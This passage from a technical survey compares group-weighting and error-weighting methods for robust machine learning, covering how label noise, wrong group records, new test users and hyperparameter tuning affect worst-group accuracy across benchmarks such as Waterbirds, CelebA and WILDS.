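Flipping 5% of the labels in each group mislabels 49 common examples and one rare one. The model disagrees with the recorded label on those 49 common examples and on 19 rare ones. Its wrong answer on the mislabeled rare example matches the wrong label, so the error set excludes that example. Of the 68 examples in the error set, 49 (72%) are mislabeled.

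If the labels are left alone and 5% of the group records are flipped instead, the recorded rare group also has 68 members, and 49 of them (72%) are really common examples.

The table shows how the total weight is divided in each case. Group weighting gives both recorded groups the same total weight. Error weighting multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by 20, and hybrid weighting does so only for misclassified examples in the recorded group with the lower accuracy.

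| Rule | Rare group's share, no faults | Rare group's share, wrong labels | Mislabeled examples' share, wrong labels | Rare group's share, wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Group weighting | 50% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Error weighting | 29% | 17% | 43% | 29% |
| Hybrid weighting | 29% | 28% | 4% | 28% |

Under error weighting, the wrong labels in the common group have a total weight of 980, compared with 931 for the correct ones. The weighted loss therefore favors a network that gives the wrong answer for common examples. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the first model's predictions differ from all of these wrong labels, they outweigh the correct ones once the upweight factor exceeds $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 19 at 5% noise and 4 at 20%.

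Hybrid weighting should do well here because it gives extra weight only to examples that appear to be misclassified and are recorded as members of the low-accuracy group. It would do badly if one group had most of the wrong labels, because that group would have low accuracy and its mislabeled examples would get the extra weight. The experiments below don't include a hybrid, so they don't test either prediction.

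### Outliers in CVaR training

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested CVaR and a related rule, $\chi^2$-DRO, which gives an example more weight the further its loss exceeds a threshold. The tests used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. On its 5,049 training examples, both rules were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

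Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times. Both rules did well on the remaining 4,049 examples. This alone doesn't prove that outliers caused the earlier problems, because the procedure may also have removed hard but correct examples. As a more direct test, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. This hardly affected ordinary training, but it made both rules inaccurate and unstable again.

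Their remedy, DORO, ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest loss and applies the rule to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR with DORO skips the ten examples with the highest loss and gives all the weight to the next 99. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original data, without added noise.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO |
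|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO helped in all six comparisons, but on CelebA and CivilComments only the gain for CVaR on CelebA clearly exceeds the margins of error.

Rare examples can have losses as high as mislabeled ones, so ignoring high-loss examples can discard both. In the worked example, ignoring the hardest 5% would drop 50 of the 68 apparent errors. If the rare and mislabeled examples had similar losses, about 14 of the 19 rare examples would be dropped, and mislabeled examples would still make up 72% of the remaining errors. On CelebA, where blond men are only 0.9% of the training images, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell at higher values.

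Zhai and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of the worst group on clean data:

$$\text{worst-group loss}\ \le\ \max\left\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\ \ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

Here $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the CVaR after removing the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data, and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. For a group that makes up 2% of the data, with 5% noise, the second term is about $34\sigma$, so the bound is almost uninformative for groups this rare. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

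### Wrong group records

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out what wrong records do to group weighting. Let $m$ be the true share of minority examples and $p$ the share of wrong records. The recorded minority share is $m'=(1-p)m+p(1-m)$. After balancing by the records, the true minority's share of the total weight is

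$$\frac12\left[\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m'}+\frac{p\,m}{1-m'}\right]$$

A minority of 2% gets 50% of the weight when the records are correct, but only 14% at $p=5\%$ and 4% at $p=20\%$. A minority of 20% still gets 42% at $p=5\%$. Errors in the records therefore harm rare groups much more than common ones. For a simplified linear model with unlimited data, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy declines steadily as errors increase and reaches the level of ordinary training when half the records are wrong.

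Their alternative, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), is a form of error weighting. It first trains a linear classifier on a network's features with a strong L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the parameters' absolute values to the loss and pushes most parameters to zero. Like JTT's first model, this classifier should rely mainly on the spurious features. RAD then upweights the examples this classifier gets wrong and retrains the network's last layer.

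The table compares the worst-group accuracy of RAD, which doesn't use group records, with that of group weighting at several rates of wrong records. All methods retrain only the last layer.

| Dataset | No weighting | Group weighting, 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
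| Colored digits | 91.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% |

Wrong group records hurt most on MultiNLI, where 10% noise removed nearly all the benefit of group weighting. They had almost no effect on Waterbirds because the images used for retraining were already balanced between land and water within each class. On CivilComments, balancing the classes alone gave 81.5%, so the group records added little.

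Stromberg and colleagues write that RAD beats methods that use group records on several datasets at only 5% noise. For datasets where noise made a clear difference, 10% is a safer threshold. At 5%, group weighting still beat RAD on MultiNLI, and discarding data to balance the recorded groups still led on CelebA, with 84.1% worst-group accuracy. RAD also needs correct group labels for tuning, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.5% to 68.4% when an L2 penalty replaced the usual one in its first step.

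### Wrong labels combined with a spurious correlation

Wrong labels harm error weighting far more than group weighting. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports worst-group accuracy after randomly flipping some of the training labels. Its results for JTT and END come from an earlier study, so small differences between these two and the other methods mean little.

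| Method | Waterbirds, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
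| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

JTT's collapse at 20% label noise fits the worked example, in which an upweighting factor above 4 makes wrong labels outweigh correct ones. The best factors on clean data were much higher, at 100 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.

Group DRO also lost 38 points on Waterbirds, which seems to contradict the idea that group weighting dilutes noise. This is probably because the groups combine the label with the background, so a wrong label also puts the example in the wrong group. At 10% noise, about 350 landbirds on land are recorded as waterbirds on land, where there are only 50 real ones. If Group DRO used groups based on the recorded labels, about 87% of the images in its waterbirds-on-land group were mislabeled landbirds. These results probably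 overstate the danger for groups defined by user, because a wrong star rating doesn't change who wrote the review.

Wrong labels hurt error weighting less when the first model's errors aren't concentrated on the mislabeled examples. In the standard colored digits, a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, but JTT still had a worst-group accuracy of 67.3%. A model that identified every digit correctly would score about 75%. The color follows the recorded label even when that label is wrong, so a first model that relies on color doesn't misclassify the mislabeled digits more often than the others.

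Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a noise-resistant training loss doesn't solve the problem, because the model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels. The mislabeled examples therefore still end up in the error set. END avoids this by selecting examples according to the model's uncertainty. KNN-RAD corrects the labels before applying RAD, by giving each example the majority label among its nearest neighbors in the network's feature space.

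KNN-RAD assumes that the neighbors of a mislabeled example are mostly labeled correctly. When labels were flipped only in the two mismatched groups of Waterbirds, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of those groups' labels flipped, 52.9% with 40%, and 7.5% with 60%. POTER's fell only from 90.0% to 78.3% over the same range.

POTER's weights depend on its reference set, not on the loss. A landbird on land that is labeled "waterbird" looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets little weight. POTER therefore needs a good reference set. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 82.5%. That drop is modest, given that about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were then landbirds.

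The experiments also used a different mix of reference groups for random noise than for noise in the small groups, but in practice the kind of noise may be unknown. On CivilComments, POTER had no advantage at 30% noise, with 63.1% compared with 62.9% for KNN-RAD and 63.3% for AFR.

### Selecting examples more cleanly

Examples can also be chosen without checking whether the model got them wrong. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) does this with SELF, a method from the earlier benchmark comparison. SELF compares a fully trained network with an earlier version of itself on held-out data, selects the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most, and fine-tunes the last layer on those examples with balanced classes. Because the selection doesn't use labels, a wrong label can't make an example more likely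 to be selected. The method can also work with as few as 20 labeled examples, few enough for someone to check each label carefully.

They argue that selecting examples by high loss finds the noisiest ones, while selecting by disagreement finds the most uncertain ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy for several selection methods.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
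|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss, early network | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement between the two | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |

Selecting examples by disagreement had a large advantage over selecting them by high loss only on CivilComments, where random selection did just as well as disagreement. Avoiding the hardest examples may have mattered more there than finding examples with disagreement. On MultiNLI, selecting by loss did better than selecting by disagreement. LaBonte and colleagues didn't add wrong labels, so their results support the argument about noise only indirectly.

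Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, instead try to recover the groups themselves. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to guess the misleading attribute, for example the background. It needs a second dataset with different group proportions, and minimizes

$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\text{KL}\Big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\ \Big\|\ P_{\text{second}}(y\mid\hat a)\Big)$$

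where $\hat a$ is the guessed attribute and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the cross-entropy between label and guess, which is low when the guess predicts the label well in training. The second measures how much the link between them changes in the other dataset. A spurious link should change, while the link between a bird's shape and its species shouldn't.

Upweighting the minority groups that GIC inferred, instead of a first model's errors, raised worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 87.2% on CelebA, but only from 83.8% to 84.1% on Waterbirds. Group DRO also did better with GIC's groups than with groups inferred from errors. On Waterbirds, it reached 75.6% with the groups inferred from errors, 80.2% with GIC's groups and 89.9% with the true groups.

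GIC itself puts some examples in the wrong group. In CelebA, 91.7% of these were women with short hair whom it classified as men. Han and Zou note that blond women can therefore fill the inferred group of blond men, much as the common examples filled the rare group in the worked example. GIC also forms groups by combining its prediction with the recorded label, so a wrong label still produces a wrong group.

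### When reweighting costs small groups more

Weighting can also harm a small group when every label and group record is correct. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common fairness method that gives an example from group $g$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

These weights make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. They do not target worst-group accuracy.

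In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the population and 13.5% of its members had a medical condition, compared with 10% of the majority. The formula gives minority members with the condition a weight of 0.79 and majority members with it a weight of 1.07, which lowers the predicted risk for the minority. Across 3,000 simulated datasets, logistic regression missed 36.8% of minority cases with these weights, up from 30.7% without them, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. When the majority had the higher risk, its share of missed cases rose by only 2.0 points.

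Smaller groups are more affected because the weights pull each group's predicted risk toward the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have revealed the effect. But the direction of the effect depends on the data. When the minority had the lower risk, the weights reduced its share of missed cases by 11.2 points. Ionescu and colleagues add that if a group's cases are under-recorded, the weights may correct part of that bias.

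These results don't apply to the group weighting rules discussed earlier. If each of the four combinations of group and outcome were treated as its own group, inverse-frequency weighting would give minority members with the condition the largest weight, about 9.3 on the same scale, instead of 0.79.

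## Real data whose test groups are new

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the ten methods from their synthetic experiment on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews and IMDB film reviews by users who weren't in the training data. Upweighting only the misclassified examples beat upweighting whole groups in only five of nine comparisons on these reviews, though it had usually done so on the synthetic data.

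### Three sets of reviewers

As in the earlier Amazon example, the task is to predict a star rating, and each user is a group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for up to five epochs. The last two columns show accuracy after ordinary training, first on held-out reviews by training users and then on reviews by new users.

| Dataset | Training users | New test users | Reviews per new user | User at the 10th percentile | Worst user |
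|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,252 | 1,334 | 75 | 57.3% → 53.3% | 24.0% → 12.0% |
| Yelp | 500 | 522 | 100 | 55.9% → 52.0% | 26.9% → 18.0% |
| IMDB | 666 | 560 | 25 or more | 48.0% → 42.9% | 20.0% → 15.0% |

The training users in the Amazon dataset were chosen at random. For IMDB and Yelp, Liu, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the new users different from the training users. They averaged DistilBERT's numerical representations of each user's reviews, then clustered users with similar averages. On IMDB, they formed two clusters and took the training users from one and the new users from the other. On Yelp, they formed six clusters and used the two that were furthest apart.

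The IMDB and Yelp splits are the closest the study comes to hiding signals in real text, because the new users write differently from the training users. But average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points on IMDB and 1.0 on Yelp, compared with 2.8 on Amazon. Unfamiliar writing doesn't seem to make reviews much harder to rate, at least as DistilBERT represents it.

### Whole users against their errors

The table shows accuracy on the worst new user, followed by accuracy on the new user at the 10th percentile.

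| Method | What it upweights | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 12.0 / 53.3 | 18.0 / 52.0 | 15.0 / 42.9 |
| Group DRO | Whole users | 8.0 / 53.3 | 27.0 / 49.0 | 10.8 / 42.0 |
| JTT | Errors, fixed set | 9.3 / 53.3 | 19.0 / 51.0 | 10.0 / 42.3 |
| Const+M | Errors, renewed every epoch | 14.7 / 53.3 | 21.0 / 53.0 | 15.0 / 44.1 |
| Worst+G | Worst user, all reviews | 12.0 / 53.3 | 20.0 / 52.0 | 22.5 / 42.9 |
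| Worst+M | Worst user, errors only | 17.3 / 53.3 | 25.0 / 53.0 | 17.5 / 43.8 |
| gDRU+G | Low-ranked users, all reviews | 17.3 / 53.3 | 24.0 / 53.0 | 18.9 / 42.9 |
| gDRU+M | Low-ranked users, errors only | 14.7 / 54.7 | 27.0 / 52.0 | 15.0 / 43.8 |
| qDRU+G | Low percentiles, all reviews | 17.3 / 54.7 | 23.0 / 53.0 | 20.0 / 45.8 |
| qDRU+M | Low percentiles, errors only | 18.7 / 53.3 | 21.0 / 52.0 | 25.0 / 43.3 |

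Under qDRU, which ranks users by percentile, the errors-only version did better for the worst user on Amazon and IMDB, and the whole-user version did better on Yelp. Across the three rules that come in both versions, errors-only weighting won five of the nine comparisons and lost four. Its average lead was 0.7 points, compared with 2.7 on the synthetic data. Neither version won on all three datasets under any one rule, or under all three rules on any one dataset. The lead was no larger on the two datasets with deliberately different users.

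qDRU+G led qDRU+M at the 10th percentile on all three datasets. It only tied for first place among all methods on Amazon and Yelp, although Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the others on this measure. The other two rules didn't show this advantage for whole-user weighting. Across all nine comparisons at the 10th percentile, the +G and +M versions won four each and tied once.

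Averaged over the three datasets, qDRU+M had the highest accuracy on the worst user (21.6%), followed by qDRU+G (20.1%). Liu, Zhang and colleagues report statistically significant leads for qDRU+M over JTT, Group DRO and the rules with a constant factor, but not over qDRU+G.

The standard methods did poorly. On the worst user, JTT averaged 12.8% and Group DRO 15.3%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary training. Group DRO tied for the best result on Yelp, but its average accuracy there was 59.2%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. Const+M beat JTT on the worst user in all three datasets after trailing it in every synthetic setting, so the synthetic experiment did not predict their ranking on real reviews.

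### Differences of one or two reviews

On Amazon, qDRU+M's lead of 18.7% to 17.3% means that it got 14 of its worst user's 75 reviews right, while qDRU+G got 13. qDRU+M's deficit at the 10th percentile is also one review. On Yelp, the two-point gap on the worst user is two reviews in 100. IMDB users wrote different numbers of reviews, but for a user with 25 to 40, a five-point gap is one or two reviews.

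Chance can easily produce such gaps. A model with a true accuracy of 18% on a user would typically get between 10 and 17 of 75 reviews right. Amazon also has a second set of 1,334 new users, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues used for validation. On these users, qDRU+M and qDRU+G had the same accuracy on the worst user (6.7%) and at the 10th percentile (54.7%). All ten methods scored between 5.3% and 8.0% on the worst user, a much narrower range than on the test users.

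However, chance can't explain the disparity between users. By the earlier calculation, chance alone would put accuracy on the worst new Amazon user at about 55%, but Koh and colleagues measured accuracies from 12% to 100% on individual users.

Little of this disparity comes from users being new. In Koh and colleagues' results, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile was 17.4 points below the average among training users and 18.1 points below it among new users. A method that adapted perfectly to new users would therefore leave most of the gap.

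Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report each method's average accuracy divided by its standard error across users. This measure includes every user, so one unusual person affects it less. It rises when the average is higher or the spread is smaller. Errors-only weighting again scored higher in five of the nine comparisons and lower in four. On Amazon, these figures imply a standard deviation across users of 14.3 points for ordinary training, 13.4 for qDRU+G, 13.2 for qDRU+M and more than 15 for JTT and Group DRO. Both versions of qDRU made accuracy slightly more even across users than ordinary training did, by nearly the same amount.

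### Ratings that the text doesn't reveal

Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 10th percentile may be a fairer target than the worst user when reviews are noisy. They also suggest that noise is why errors-only weighting did less well on real data, but they did not test this.

An example shows how this could work. Suppose the model gets 40 of a user's 100 training reviews wrong, and the text of 20 of those gives no clue to the rating. If the user's weight is 3.58, these 20 reviews carry 20% of the user's total weight under whole-user weighting and 35% under errors-only weighting. Their total weight is the same in both cases, but whole-user weighting also raises the weight of the 60 predictable reviews that the model gets right.

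Two results don't fit this explanation well. Const+M upweights every user's errors, so noise should hurt it too, but it did at least as well as ordinary training on both measures in the table. Errors-only weighting also did well on the synthetic labels, which were noisy too. Noise might still matter if a few users have most of the unpredictable ratings, because those users would rank near the bottom and get the largest weights. To test the explanation, researchers could change a known share of training ratings, either evenly across users or only for a few, and see whether errors-only weighting falls behind.

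Another problem is that users have different standards. Suppose half of all reviewers are strict and half are lenient, and both write that a product works well. The strict reviewers give it four stars 90% of the time and five stars otherwise, while the lenient ones give it five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise. A classifier that sees only this text must predict the same rating for both groups.

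| Prediction | Accuracy on strict users | Accuracy on lenient users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always four stars | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Always five stars | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Four for strict users, five for lenient ones | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Changing the training weights can move the classifier from the first row to the second, but never to the third. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves bounds on how much a classifier can gain from information about the user. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest ratings once that information is available. If "disagree" means that the best classifiers with and without the information predict different ratings, then

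$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{disagree})\big]\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{text only}}-\text{error}_{\text{text and user}}\ \le\ P(\text{disagree})$$

In the example, the classifiers disagree on the lenient half of users, where $\gamma$ is 0.6. The lower bound is therefore 30 points, which equals the gain from 55% to 85%, and the upper bound is 50 points.

Koh and colleagues also warn that some users may write reviews that give little indication of their ratings, and more information about those users might not help. They could not measure how much of the disparity this explains, because each user has too few reviews to train a separate model.

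### Group weighting on ten real datasets

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO on all ten WILDS datasets. The measure varies by dataset, but higher is better in every row. All values are percentages except PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

| Dataset and task | What is new at test time | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | Cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
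| Camelyon17, tumors | Hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of molecules | Molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | Places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| FMoW, land use | Years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | Countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, star ratings | Users | 53.8 | 53.3 |
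| Py150, code completion | Code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Nothing | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO won only on CivilComments, the one dataset whose test groups all occur in training. On some datasets, such as Camelyon17 and Amazon, it lost by no more than the variation between runs, but it lost by much more on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA. Focusing on the hardest training hospital or camera evidently doesn't prepare a model for a new one.

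Most of these measures are averages over the test set, so they could hide gains on the worst new group. But the Amazon score is accuracy at the 10th percentile, and Group DRO made no clear difference there. It also had no advantage over ordinary training among familiar Amazon users, scoring 55.8% at the 10th percentile compared with 57.3%. Koh and colleagues did not test error weighting, so we can't tell from the table whether it would have done better.

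### Attributes absent from training

Three of the image datasets in Yang and colleagues' comparison test attribute generalization, a shift in which an attribute that never occurs with a given label in training appears with that label at test time. The attribute may be missing from training altogether, or it may occur there only with other labels.

NICO++ mostly tests the second situation. Its 60 kinds of object and six contexts make 360 groups, and Mahajan and colleagues report that 337 of these occur in training. Only 23 groups are missing, and leaving out a whole context would remove 60, so every context must occur in training with some objects. Living17 is closer to the first situation. According to *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), the test images show subclasses that never occur in training, as if a network learned to recognize dogs from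 some breeds and then had to recognize others.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse frequency | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 77.0 ± 0.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 25.0 ± 0.0 | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| Living17 | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 28.3 ± 1.1 |

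Ordinary training averaged 46.5% over the three datasets, Group DRO 46.2% and JTT 45.3%. Group DRO's gain on Living17 amounts to about three images, since each class has about 100 test images. The NICO++ scores are also uncertain because the test set averages only 49 images per group. Scores of exactly 25.0% in every run suggest that the worst group is even smaller.

These results provide little evidence about whether group weighting helps on new groups. The methods had no attribute information in this part of the study, so Group DRO and inverse-frequency weighting used the class labels as groups. On ImageNetBG and Living17, inverse-frequency weighting had exactly the same results as ordinary training, presumably because the classes were already balanced.

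Yang and colleagues also balanced the training of a network's features and its final classifier separately. Balancing either one lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.4 points on datasets with attribute generalization. Balancing the classifier raised it by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with imbalanced classes. This fits the earlier point that weighting can't supply what the training data lack. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections, however, consistently improved worst-group accuracy across their benchmark.

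### Changes inside small groups

A known group can also change between training and test. Hierarchical Group DRO, from Jo and colleagues, prepares for such changes by combining group weights with small shifts in the network's features. If $z(x)$ is the network's internal representation of image $x$ just before the last layer, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\beta}\ \sum_g \beta_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\,\le\,\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell(z',y;\theta)\Big]$$

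The $\beta_g$ are group weights, as in ordinary Group DRO. For each training image, the algorithm moves the representation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, updates the group's weight using the new loss, and trains the network on the moved representation. The limit on this distance is larger for smaller groups. On CelebA, it is about seven times as large for blond men as for women who aren't blond.

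Jo and colleagues tested their method by changing the smallest group in three datasets, including the CelebA test with glasses described earlier. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without the change.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training → test | Group DRO, no change | Group DRO, changed | Hierarchical, no change | Hierarchical, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Upright → rotated by 90° | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
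| Waterbirds | Waterfowl → seabirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | No glasses → glasses | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The unchanged Waterbirds results use corrected labels, because the original dataset wrongly labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

Only the rotated digits contain something absent from training. On the other two datasets, Jo and colleagues changed only the smallest group's training images, so the training data still included seabirds on water and other people wearing glasses. Accuracy dropped most on CelebA, which suggests that a new combination of familiar features can be harder than a completely new feature. Hierarchical Group DRO reduced the drop there, but its accuracy still fell by 18 points.

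Three other methods that use group labels had worst-group accuracies between 50.3% and 60.6% on the changed CelebA. Jo and colleagues left JTT out of these tests because it doesn't use group labels in training. It is therefore still unclear whether error weighting copes better with changes inside groups.

### Newer methods and larger models

*Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which adapts large pretrained image models using metadata such as where an image came from, shows how much the definition of groups matters. On cell images, robust training scored 52.5% with cell lines as groups but only 42.3% with the laboratory plates that held the cells. The paper attributes the gap to very fine groups fragmenting the training. This might also help explain Group DRO's weak results on Amazon, where it had to weight 1,252 separate users. The paper doesn't settle whether to upweight whole users or only their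 misclassified examples.

Group weighting can work well in larger language models when the groups are familiar. *STaR-DRO* reports that, on Llama-3.3-70B, its method had a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine predefined groups. Standard Group DRO also improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but STaR-DRO's loss was lower than standard Group DRO's by an average of 34.4% per group. These groups were categories in the task, so the results don't show how either method would perform on new users.

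Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared Group DRO with JTT on clinical notes and hate speech from known sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The test data came from the same sources, but with this link between source and label reversed. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both ordinary training and Group DRO, and 58% for JTT. Balancing the training data to remove the link raised it to 65% when they discarded examples and 64% when they repeated them.

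Another approach is to set the weights when a new group arrives. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train a separate classifier for each training group, along with a network that represents each group's style. For a new group, they use unlabeled examples to find the $K$ training groups with the most similar styles. If $d_e$ is the distance to group $e$, its classifier gets the weight

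$$w_e=\frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the $K$ nearest groups and $\tau$ controls how evenly they share the weight. With $\tau=1$ and three groups at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A new reviewer who writes like the strict training users would then get predictions mainly from classifiers trained on strict users, which no single set of training weights can provide.

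Jiang and colleagues report higher overall and group-averaged accuracy on satellite images and on wildlife photographs grouped by location, but we can't tell from these averages whether the worst group improved. Their error bound also includes a term proportional to $(K/E)^{1/d}$, where $E$ is the number of training groups and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With 1,252 groups and $K=10$, $(K/E)^{1/d}$ is 0.09 for two dimensions but 0.62 for ten, so even a large training set may contain no close match for a new group. The proof assumes that new groups come from the same population of styles as the training groups, so the bound doesn't cover a user whose style lies outside that population.

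## How tuning affects the comparison

Researchers usually try several settings for each method and report the version that does best on a validation set. The rule for choosing that version can change which method appears best.

### Choosing by average accuracy

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned three error-weighting methods by worst-group validation accuracy and, separately, by average validation accuracy. The table shows the worst-group test accuracy for each.

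| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When the three methods were tuned for average rather than worst-group accuracy, JTT's lead over CVaR on Waterbirds shrank from 10.8 points to 0.5, and Learning from Failure fell from second place to last on both datasets. All three then had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. That comparison favors ordinary training, however, because it was still tuned for the worst group.

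CelebA shows why average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the images, so raising accuracy on them from 40.6% to 81.1% adds only about 0.35 points to the average. But the version of JTT that achieved 81.1% had an average accuracy 7.6 points below that of ordinary training. Choosing settings by average accuracy therefore tends to reject those that help the worst group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that it typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, under which weighting loses its effect.

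Error weighting therefore still needs group labels in the validation set, to show which first-stage length and upweight factor help the worst group.

Group weighting has the same problem, even when every training example has a group label. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy each method lost when they chose its settings by average accuracy. The table gives means over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

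| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class balancing by sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class balancing by discarding | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group balancing by sampling | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group balancing by discarding | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT went from slightly above ordinary training to 3.5 points below it, and balancing groups by discarding data overtook Group DRO. This balancing method also depended least on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12.

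### How small the labeled validation set can be

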